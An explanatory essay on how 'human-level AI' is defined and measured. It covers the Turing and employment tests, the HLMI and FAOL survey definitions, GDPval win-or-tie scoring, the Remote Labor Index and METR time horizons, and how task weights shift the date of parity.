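# Performance parity and human-level AI: whether gradual replacement of human judgement would be a recognisable milestone

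## What "human level" means and why a single milestone was expected

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly everything a human can do. Forecasters often ask in which year AI will reach that level, which assumes that there will be such a year. This is not obvious if AI replaces human judgement gradually. Suppose an insurer lets AI take over the judgements in its claims department one at a time. In January the software starts sorting incoming claims by urgency, and in June it starts estimating damage to cars from photographs. The year after, it decides small claims, then large ones, and eventually it answers appeals as well. By then no person in the department decides anything, but it is hard to say when AI reached human level, because each handover was small and even the last one doesn't seem like a turning point.

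Part of the difficulty is that "human-level AI" has several meanings. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, gives the definition above but adds that several variants of it need to be distinguished. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Artificial intelligence* uses the average or typical human as the standard, and in one sense of the term the machine must match that person in each capacity separately. Many writers also treat the term as a synonym for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI with broad, human-like competence. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a chronological collection, credits the physicist Mark Gubrud with the first recorded use of "AGI" in 1997, and Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg with spreading it after 2002, when Goertzel needed a title for a book. "AGI" came without an agreed test, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called it "weakly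 defined" in 2025.

Performance parity is a narrower notion. AI reaches it on a task when graders judge its output at least as good as that of a stated human comparator, such as a typical worker or an experienced professional. The insurer can check parity on car damage by comparing the software's estimates with those of its assessors. It is much less clear what to check for "human level" as a whole. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds at least three unstated parameters in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Most of the disagreement about definitions comes from people filling these in differently.

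### Passing for a person and holding down a job

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test in 1950. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. A machine passes if judges cannot tell it from a person, so the result is a yes or a no.

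Whether a program passes the Turing test depends on the rules used. *What is AGI?* (2013), an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that to win the $100,000 Loebner Prize, a program would probably have to fool half the judges over 30 minutes of free conversation while also interpreting sound and images. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen set easier terms in 2025. According to *Artificial general intelligence* (2026), an encyclopaedia article, judges in their study took OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute text chats, which met the researchers' own criterion for a pass. OpenAI did not treat this as the arrival of AGI. In the same year, Altman wrote only that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view.

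Critics had long doubted that passing the Turing test would mean much. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, listed their objections that the test is too behavioural, relies too heavily on language, and has no tie to the physical world. In the same issue of *AI Magazine*, Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founding researchers, suggested replacing it with what he called the employment test. In the main passage, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform in order to pass, and progress towards human-level AI can be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines perform acceptably. Nilsson took his sample from a public list of job classifications, which contained more than 1,500 jobs by the count in Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. The list included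 paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, computer programmer, and marriage and family counsellor. He expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of these, and he answered by asking what else they thought "human-level" meant, since humans do all of them. *Beyond the Turing Test*, a more recent essay, likewise changes the key question about AI from whether it can think to whether it can hold down a job.

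According to MIRI, Nilsson then refined the test so that it required only the capability to automate the jobs, whether or not anyone had actually done so. He thought many jobs would vanish anyway, as making buggy whips had.

Unlike Turing's measure, Nilsson's is a fraction, which can rise gradually from 10% to 60% to 95% without any distinct event along the way. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes Nilsson as writing that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do "most" of the tasks people perform for pay. This sets a necessary condition somewhere above half, but doesn't specify the fraction at which AI would reach human level.

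It is also unclear how to score the fraction. MIRI suggests a vocational exam for every important job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial lorry licence, but concedes that this would be a little unfair because probably no single human could pass a long list of them. The AI would then be compared with the whole workforce instead of with any one person. Ernest Davis, in a chapter for the OECD, raises the more basic worry that an AI's score on such exams can mislead, because test designers built them to tell humans apart. A licensing exam can leave out abilities that every human candidate is presumed to have. *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) proposes avoiding exams altogether and measuring what an AI can do in the world by how much money it earns.

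### Definitions with a threshold

OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a threshold by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform or whether they may cost more than a person. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) adopt a similar definition and admit that it is ambiguous about which tasks qualify and what "most" means.

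Surveys of AI researchers need a tighter definition, because respondents have to estimate the year it will be met. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) put the same definition to a much larger group, with two instructions. Respondents should ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member, and "think feasibility, not adoption". The first instruction excludes cases where society wants a human as such, however well a machine might deliberate, and the second excludes the question of whether anyone buys the machines.

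The same researchers asked separately about full automation of labour (FAOL), which concerns occupations instead of tasks. An occupation is fully automatable if machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, without human help. FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, even if nobody has built the machines. The two instructions for the question about tasks also apply to this one.

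HLMI has had other meanings. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it in 2014 for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided established terms such as AGI so as not to associate their questionnaire with any school of thought. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses HLMI to stand for human-level machine intelligence. Its definition specifies most of the parameters, requiring machines to collectively do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do that task in 2019.

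| Definition | How much of the work | Human comparator | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test (2005) | A fraction of jobs, with no cut-off | None named; the work must be acceptable | Not stated |
| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom, 2014) | Most professions | A typical human | Not stated |
| AGI (OpenAI charter, 2018) | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | Not stated |
| HLMI (2019 survey) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid for the task | Not stated |
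| HLMI (2016 and 2023 surveys) | Every task | Human workers | Lower than theirs |
| FAOL (2016 and 2023 surveys) | Every occupation | Human workers | Lower than theirs |

Machines that beat the median paid worker at 95% of tasks but cost twice as much as the worker would count as HLMI under the 2019 wording. They would not count under the 2023 wording, because they don't beat workers at every task and they cost more, either of which would rule them out. No further fact about the machines would settle which verdict is right.

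### Ten-billion-dollar workers, cheap haircuts and human waiters

AI Impacts illustrates the gaps with several small cases, one of which concerns cost. In common usage, an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year can be called human-level or not, so AI Impacts distinguishes human level at any cost from human level at human cost. The any-cost sense matters for how people will respond to the machine's existence, or whether it might acquire resources illicitly. Only the human-cost sense is relevant to the labour market and the insurer's claims department.

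"Human level" also leaves open which human traits count. People usually mean economically valuable skills, and sometimes a narrower set, such as the ability to do AI research. Hardly anyone requires the machine to look like a person. The set has shrunk over time. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks once it became clear how badly machines handle physical objects. AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection, which excludes Nilsson's dishwasher and roofer's helper.

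Haircuts are a harder case. Suppose AI replaces every hairdresser, and its haircuts are slightly worse in some respect but very cheap. If this does not count as human level, then AI could replace all humans everywhere without ever reaching human level. If it does count, the line has to be drawn somewhere else. Buyer preference cannot be that line, because many existing machines already make things that buyers prefer to the human product, and nobody calls those machines human-level. The definitions above give different answers. Nilsson asked only for acceptable work, so the cheap haircut qualifies. HLMI requires work that is both better and cheaper, so it would remain unmet even after AI had replaced every hairdresser.

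The mismatch is reversed for waiters, since a machine may do the job perfectly well while a small group of customers still prefers a human. AI Impacts thinks this preference would make little difference, and concludes that a definition requiring AI to displace people from every useful job sets the bar too high. The jury instruction in the surveys probably excludes the waiter case, if being human counts as an intrinsic advantage in that job, but it doesn't resolve the haircut case.

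The term "human level" also leaves open whether someone must already have built the system, and whether it must be on sale in some quantity at some price. For the 39 narrower tasks in their survey, Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in under a year, whether or not it would choose to. By this definition, AI can have an ability before anyone has built a machine that has it.

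### Ability, replacement and recognition

Much of the trouble in these cases comes from treating three separate events as one. Ability means AI can do the work. Replacement means AI does the work or makes the decisions in place of people. Recognition means people agree that a threshold has been crossed. These can happen at different times. In the claims department, a model might match experienced assessors on car damage in 2027, the insurer might hand the task over in 2030, and the trade might not begin to talk of human-level claims handling until 2035, if ever.

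Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major impact on labour before 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things. Even if statisticians measured large effects on employment, people might still disagree over whether to call the cause AGI.

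People easily confuse one event with another, even with a written warning. HLMI and FAOL seem almost the same, yet the aggregate forecast in 2023 reached a 50% chance for HLMI in 2047 and for FAOL in 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but one explanation they consider is that some respondents thought FAOL required adoption, contrary to the wording of the question. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their summary, which describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

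The events need not come in the order ability, replacement, recognition either. In the haircut case, replacement is complete although parity never arrives. Recognition has an even less definite place in the order, since some prominent computer scientists, as Scientific American reported in 2024, already considered large language models to be AGI, while many of their colleagues disagreed. Aguilera Briones argues that more evidence about capabilities will not by itself end such disputes, because rival definitions refer to different achievements and reflect different values. Whoever sets the definition also determines when AGI can be declared, and company valuations, regulation and contractual rights (as between Microsoft and OpenAI) can depend on that. He scored the definitions himself and acknowledges that his scoring still needs independent testing, but the point about incentives does not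 depend on the scores.

### One machine, one date

The expectation that human-level AI would arrive on a single date began with the idea that it would be a single machine. Turing showed that one universal computer could do the work of any other, and concluded that there is no need for "an infinity of different machines doing different jobs", a remark Nilsson quoted on his lecture slides. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, predicted in 1970 that a machine would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. If one machine will do all this, people naturally ask when it will be switched on. But Turing's remark doesn't support expecting a single date, because he went on to say that the office work of programming would replace building a new machine for each job, and programs can arrive one by one over decades.

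Some researchers went further and hoped that success at one well-chosen task would show that a machine had general intelligence. Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor", and as late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine ultra-intelligence very close. They seem to have reasoned that because people use general intelligence to play chess, a machine that mastered it must have general intelligence too. Newell and his co-authors acknowledged that a machine might instead succeed by a trick that differed from human thought as the wheel differs from the leg. IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but, as Adams and colleagues note, could not readily apply its skill to any other problem without substantial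 reprogramming by people.

The AGI movement, to which Adams and colleagues belong, responded by returning to the idea of a single machine with the full breadth of human abilities. Their roadmap follows a child's development from birth to adulthood, with tests as milestones. This allows for gradual progress, but a child's abilities develop more or less together, so one can say roughly when the child has become an adult. Machines have developed less evenly. MIRI imagined combining the best specialised programs of 2013 into one "Kludge AI", which would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most. AI Impacts argues that if human level means being at least as good as a person at each skill, then by the time the weakest skill qualifies, many of the others will be far beyond any human's, and the machine will look "very super-human".

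Nilsson makes the best case for expecting a single milestone. He wanted researchers to stop building special-purpose systems and to build one "educable" system that could learn any of thousands of jobs as people do. If that system had come first, its arrival would have been the milestone, and it would have learned the jobs soon afterwards. MIRI supposes that such a system, with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep, would train itself much faster than a person could. Whether to expect a single milestone therefore depends on whether one underlying capacity produces the many abilities. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, which is some evidence for a common factor in humans, although the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Even so, this evidence would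 not transfer easily to machines. MIRI points out that a Kludge AI, made of many separate programs, would probably show the same correlations, because extra hardware would improve many of those programs at once.

Altman said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", and that people would probably not agree on the month or even the year. By then, the survey definitions no longer required a single machine. They used the plural "machines", and the 2019 version referred to machines "collectively". A large enough collection of specialist programs could meet these definitions, and its owners could assemble it the way the insurer automated its claims department.

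## How performance parity is measured on a single task

The insurer can test whether its software estimates car damage as well as its assessors do, but the same software can pass or fail depending on any of five choices the insurer has to make first. It has to choose which assessors to compare the software with, because the software may outperform a trainee but not an assessor with twenty years' experience. It also has to choose a measure of quality, such as how close each estimate comes to the final repair bill, or which of two estimates a senior assessor prefers. The third choice is how often the software must reach that quality, since software that does well on nine cars and badly misjudges the tenth can have a good average and still be unusable. The insurer also has to decide whether the software's cost includes the wages of whoever checks its estimates, and whether the software receives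 a complete file of photographs or has to request missing ones from the garage.

GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in September 2025, settles these choices for a wide range of office work.

### How GDPval compares AI with professionals

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if a language model classified at least 60% of its tasks, as listed in a US Department of Labor database, as digital. This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. They include lawyers, software developers, pharmacists and order clerks. They also include registered nurses, although GDPval covers only the work nurses can produce at a computer,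 such as care plans.

Professionals from these occupations wrote the tasks. They needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average, and they had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable that the professional produced. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises a task from a private investigation firm, in which a supervisor must compile a report on an insurance claim from the reports of two field investigators. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* describes another, in which a mechanical engineer designs a test bench for a cable winding system and delivers a 3D model and a slide presentation. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Reviewers checked each task about five times, and its writer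 revised it between reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, but the published scores come from a subset of 220, five for each occupation.

To grade a model, an expert from the relevant occupation reads the request and the reference files, then ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them the professional's. Grading takes more than an hour on average. In OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), graders rate the AI's deliverable as "better" than, "as good as" or "worse than" the human one. For the main results, each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

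The AI's work is compared with a single piece of work by an experienced professional, which is a higher standard than the average worker's. The standard may be even higher than it looks, because the professional also wrote the request and presumably knew better than anyone what it required.

GDPval measures quality by the preference of another professional. Graders can consider structure, style and appearance as well as correctness, so it can cover work that has no single right answer. But professionals often disagree. Human graders agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed a second group of experts the deliverables from OpenAI's GPT-5 that had lost their comparisons, 23% of the new ratings favoured the AI's version.

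The grading was also not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader with strong feelings about AI could have used these clues to mark AI work up or down. Brand and Burnham, who work with the research organisation Epoch AI, also note that little is known about how the graders made their comparisons. The graders may have judged the work as a paying customer would, or responded to superficial features.

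### From 47.6% to 84.9%

The main score is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders rate the AI's work as good as or better than the human's. The highest score in the 2025 paper was 47.6%, for Claude Opus 4.1. Patwardhan and colleagues first described this as just over half of the tasks, then corrected it to just under half in a later version. GPT-5 scored about 39%, and GPT-4o, from spring 2024, scored 12.5%. Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their scores fell steadily as tasks got longer.

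Three months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reported 70.9% for that model and claimed that it outperformed industry professionals at well-specified knowledge work. Patwardhan and colleagues updated their results for a poster at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Several models were above what the poster called the 50% parity line, and the top model scored roughly 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9% for the new model, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

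On these figures, OpenAI's models went from well below the line to well above it between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which came out within about half a year of each other. OpenAI designed the test and published all of these scores, including its competitors'. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed, which could raise scores over time. One task is to analyse the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened. With so few tasks affected, this could explain only a small part of the rise.

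OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) pointed out that GDPval was missing from the launch materials, and found this odd because OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work and GDPval is its own test of such work. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, has tables of results for computer use, professional work, coding and science, but none of them includes a GDPval score.

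The comparison with people had disappeared earlier, in July, when OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported a rating on GDPval-AA instead of a win-or-tie rate. GDPval-AA is a version of the test by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. It uses OpenAI's tasks but compares the models' deliverables with one another, and converts the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. The comparison includes no human work, so a model rated 1866 could be better or worse than a professional. Of the GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra launches, only GPT-5.5's included a GDPval score against people.

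OpenAI doesn't say why it left the score off the Astra page. One plausible reason is that there was little room left for improvement. Brand and Burnham had already judged GDPval the closest to saturation of the three tests they reviewed in February, and GPT-5.5 scored only 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4. Graders disagree so often that even a much better model would probably lose some comparisons.

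### How to count a tie

The meaning of a 50% parity line depends on how ties are counted. Suppose graders make 100 comparisons, and the AI wins 35, ties 20 and loses 45. It scores 55% if ties count as successes, which is above the line, but 35% if only wins count.

| Treatment of ties | AI's score | Against a 50% line |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wins | 55% | Above |
| Count as half a win | 45% | Below |
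| Left out | 44% (35 of 80) | Below |
| Count as losses | 35% | Below |

The AI has reached parity by the first rule and missed it by the others, although the graders' verdicts are the same throughout.

The first rule is generous if parity means being equally good overall. If graders cannot separate the work of two equally able professionals in 20 comparisons out of 100, each professional would win about 40 of the other 80 and have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. Equals score 50% plus half the share of ties, so an AI that scored 55% with the same share of ties would be weaker than the professional it was compared with. Counting a tie as half a win avoids the problem, because equals then always score 50%.

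There is still a good case for the win-or-tie rate, which measures how often a customer could take the AI's version without losing quality. That is what someone thinking of replacing a professional wants to know. Brand and Burnham consider the win-or-tie rate the most informative figure because some human deliverables leave little room for improvement, so it is unclear how high the rate of outright wins could go. Practice varies even within one organisation, since Epoch AI's GDPval page shows the win rate by default and offers wins plus ties as an alternative.

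The treatment of ties mattered less for the best models by early 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score of 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties, which gives 67% if a tie counts as half a win. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had 50% wins and 21% ties, or 60.5% by the same rule. Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 47.6% with ties included, so it was below 50% by every rule. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, and would fall below 50% under the half-win rule only if about 70% of its comparisons had been ties. The treatment of ties therefore affects the date when AI crossed 50% on GDPval, but hardly affects whether it did.

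### Checking, context and help

An expert took 404 minutes on average to complete one of the 220 tasks, at a cost of $361 in wages. GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, but only if nobody checks its work. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore worked out the savings for a more realistic arrangement. A professional lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

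M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the time the model takes, R is the time for the review, w is the model's win rate and H is the time the professional needs to do the task alone. A review took 109 minutes on average. For GPT-5, with a win rate of 39%, the total comes to about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than having the professional do everything. With GPT-4o, which rarely won, the professional would have finished sooner without it.

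By this formula, trying the model first saves time once it wins about 28% of comparisons, so AI can be worth using when it is still far from parity. But even a model that won every comparison would make the work less than four times faster if someone still spent 109 minutes checking each result. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because it leaves out the time that offices spend checking people's work. It also leaves out the cost of disastrous mistakes, and including that would favour the professional.

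Experts who rated the severity of GPT-5's failures most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were catastrophic, a category that included insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so this suggests roughly two catastrophic deliverables in every hundred. The win-or-tie rate counts a catastrophic deliverable the same as a report that is slightly less thorough than the professional's. An insurer might accept slightly weaker reports every day and still refuse to use the software because of the catastrophic failures.

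GDPval also gives the model more context than a worker usually gets. The request explains what to produce, and the reference files contain the necessary material. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of this context by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average. They removed details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter versions because it struggled to work out the missing context. In much real work, the worker must also decide what to produce. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right thing to write. GDPval leaves out such conversations, along with second drafts, tasks that need a lot of tacit knowledge, and work in a company's own software.

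A model's score also depends on how much help it receives. Patwardhan and colleagues report that more reasoning time raised GPT-5's score by up to 6.1 percentage points. Better instructions and tools raised it by about five. The instructions were mainly to convert its files into images and check them for errors before submitting. Five points would have put Claude Opus 4.1 above parity, so a parity claim applies to a model with a particular set-up, not to the model alone.

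### Tests of whole projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses similar grading and gives a very different result. Its 240 projects are real jobs that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork. One was a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of their features, which took the freelancer a reported 60 hours. Another was an arrangement of *Singing in the Rain* for particular instruments. The average project took 29 hours and cost the client about $600. Each freelancer had worked at least 2,000 hours on Upwork. Experts compare the AI's output with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would consider it "at least as good".

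A tie counts in the AI's favour, as in GDPval's win-or-tie rate. In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval but 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham compare the two with APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor.

| Test | Kind of work | Average human time | Grading | Top score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing, in 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare AI and human work | 74% |
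| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | A model checks the work against a list of criteria | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Design, video, audio and other multimedia | 29 hours | Experts compare AI and human work | 4% |

A difference in the models cannot explain the gap, because Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on the Remote Labor Index and was also well ahead of GPT-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval.

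The length of the work is one likely reason. A long project has many parts, and a client may reject all of it if one part is bad. If an AI produced the 3D model and each of the five animations to a professional standard 80% of the time, and its failures were independent, all six would be good enough only about 26% of the time. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the tasks in APEX-Agents are shorter than GDPval's and the scores are still much lower. APEX-Agents gives the model a disorderly set of files, including duplicates and material from unrelated projects, whereas GDPval supplies only what the task needs. The APEX-Agents tasks were also revised to make them harder for models, and they are graded against a list of criteria, whereas GDPval compares the model's work with a human's, so one cannot attribute the whole difference in scores to the disorderly files.

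Multimedia work is another reason, because models are generally weaker with images, sound and video than with text. Such uneven ability makes it hard to generalise from any single test. The tools also matter. In one set-up for the Remote Labor Index, models worked on a Linux computer, which does not run Photoshop, and had to use less capable programs. In another, a separate Google model generated the videos, so the model under test lost marks for the Google model's trouble with written text. At first, models also had only one hour for projects that had taken people days. The organisers later extended the time and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. Brand and Burnham suspect that better tools would raise the scores. These results predate GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they are a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

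Agents' Last Exam has more recent results. OpenAI describes it as an evaluation of long-running professional workflows across 55 fields. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol set a new high of 53.6%, or 52.7% according to a table on the same page. Astra reached 59.3% in September, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 55.5%. These scores are much higher than those on the Remote Labor Index, but they don't compare models with people. Neither of OpenAI's launch pages gives a human result on this test, so 59.3% could be above or below what a professional would achieve. The set-up also affects scores here. Claude Fable 5 scored 40.5% in OpenAI's July figures and 48.7% in the September ones, which use each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort.

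Brand and Burnham expect progress on the three tests they reviewed to go along with real usefulness, but they do not think even a perfect score would mean AI could do the jobs from start to finish. In all three, the model receives one fixed request and hands in one result, while people at work ask questions, receive feedback and keep track of what else the company is doing. The 74% score is for matching a professional on self-contained pieces of office work, and the 4% score is for matching one on multimedia projects lasting several days, so the gap does not show that only one of the tests measures parity correctly.

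### Succeeding half the time or four times in five

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, instead measures how long a task can be before a model becomes unlikely to complete it. A task's length is the time it takes skilled people, and METR estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its estimated chance of success is 50%, and its 80% time horizon is defined in the same way.

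A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Suppose a model completes 95% of tasks that take a person ten minutes, 80% of those that take an hour and 50% of those that take four hours. Its 80% horizon is one hour and its 50% horizon is four. If a typical insurance claim takes an assessor two hours, it falls within the model's 50% horizon but beyond its 80% horizon. The appropriate standard depends on the consequences of failure. Someone who can quickly see whether the model has succeeded may be happy with 50%, because it is easy to try again. An insurer that sends out decisions without review would probably want much more than 80%. Neither horizon measures how often the model outperforms people, because people's times are used only to set the length of each task, and people may fail some of the tasks themselves.

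The time horizons of the newest models are hard to measure. In 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need enough tasks on which it fails about as often as it succeeds. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks available, they have to extend the curve beyond their data, and the result depends heavily on the shape they assume for it. Such assumptions had already affected estimates in March 2026, when METR corrected its modelling and some recent values fell by up to 20%. The 80% horizon is less affected because it corresponds to shorter tasks.

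## From single tasks to the work people do

Once the insurer has tested its software on car damage, it can run similar tests for every other task in the claims department. To turn the results into a claim about the department's work as a whole, it also has to decide how much each task counts. The share of work at parity is

S(t) = Σ wᵢ, summed over every task i on which AI meets the human standard at time t

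where wᵢ is the weight of task i. The weights of all the tasks, including those AI cannot yet do, add up to 1. The same formula works for a whole economy. A definition of human-level AI that mentions "most" work or "over 90%" of tasks sets a minimum for S(t), and one that mentions "every" task requires S(t) to equal 1.

### Hours, wages and job titles

Suppose the claims department needs 1,000 hours of work a week. Clerks spend 600 hours sorting claims at $20 an hour, assessors spend 300 estimating damage at $40, and lawyers spend 100 on appeals at $160.

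| Task | Share of hours | Share of wages | Share of job titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting claims (clerks) | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| Estimating damage (assessors) | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| Deciding appeals (lawyers) | 10% | 40% | 33% |

If the software reaches parity on sorting alone, it can do most of the department's work measured by hours, but only 30% measured by wages. If it reaches parity on damage and appeals instead, it can do 40% of the work by hours and 70% by wages.

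Which weights to use depends on the question. Weighting by hours measures how much of people's time AI could free up, and weighting by wages measures how much an employer could save. Weighting by wages gives no weight to unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children. Nilsson's employment test counts job titles, so an occupation with a thousand workers counts as much as one with a million. GDPval does much the same by taking an equal number of tasks from each occupation.

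The weights have to come from a fixed year. Suppose the software takes over sorting and the clerks leave. The people who remain work a total of 400 hours a week, all on tasks where the software falls short. Recalculating the weights from current human hours would cut the share of work at parity from 60% to zero, although the software is as good as before. With current hours as weights, the share could never stay high for long, because people stop doing the tasks that machines do well.

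AI companies have begun to estimate such shares for their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that over 90% of its AI research and development is at or above "AI collaborates", which is level 3 on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). The share that reaches level 4 or 5 can be no higher than this. A reader who sees the 90% without the scale could easily mistake it for the share that AI does alone. The estimate also describes how Anthropic uses AI, which does not establish whether AI has reached parity.

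The same paper reports that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour, so agents account for about 85% of the total workdays. But the agents may spend many of their days on work that nobody would have paid a person to do, so they haven't necessarily taken over 85% of what the researchers did before.

### Most of the work, nine-tenths of it, and all of it

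Suppose AI reaches parity on the world's work in four stages. Tasks that make up 40% of working hours reach it in 2026, another 30% in 2029, another 20% in 2034 and the last 10% in 2045. Suppose also that the later tasks tend to be better paid, as in the last column.

| Year | Hours newly at parity | Total at parity, by hours | Total at parity, by wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40% | 40% | 25% |
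| 2029 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 2034 | 20% | 90% | 70% |
| 2045 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

If tasks are weighted by hours, AI can do most of the work in 2029, nine-tenths of it in 2034 and all of it in 2045. Three forecasters could therefore agree about every task and still give dates for human-level AI as much as 16 years apart. If tasks are weighted by wages, AI can do exactly half of the work in 2029, so it doesn't reach "most" until 2034 or nine-tenths until 2045. Even the difference between "90%" and "over 90%" can matter. The 2019 survey asked for "over 90%" of tasks, and if those tasks are weighted by hours, AI meets that condition only in 2045, because it can do exactly 90% in 2034.

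If a definition of human-level AI requires every task, it is met only when AI can do the last one. Adding tasks to the list can delay that date but never bring it forward. If the last 10% of hours consisted of physical work, leaving physical work out of the definition would move the arrival of human-level AI from 2045 to 2034.

Evidence usually comes as success rates rather than dates of parity. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% of the time in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. Their projection is for work of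 "minimally sufficient quality", a lower bar than matching an experienced professional.

An overall success rate of 70% doesn't show what share of the tasks AI can do as well as people. Suppose an insurer needs software that succeeds at least 90% of the time. If AI succeeds in 70% of its attempts at every task, no task meets that standard. If it always succeeds at 70 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 30, 70% of the tasks do.

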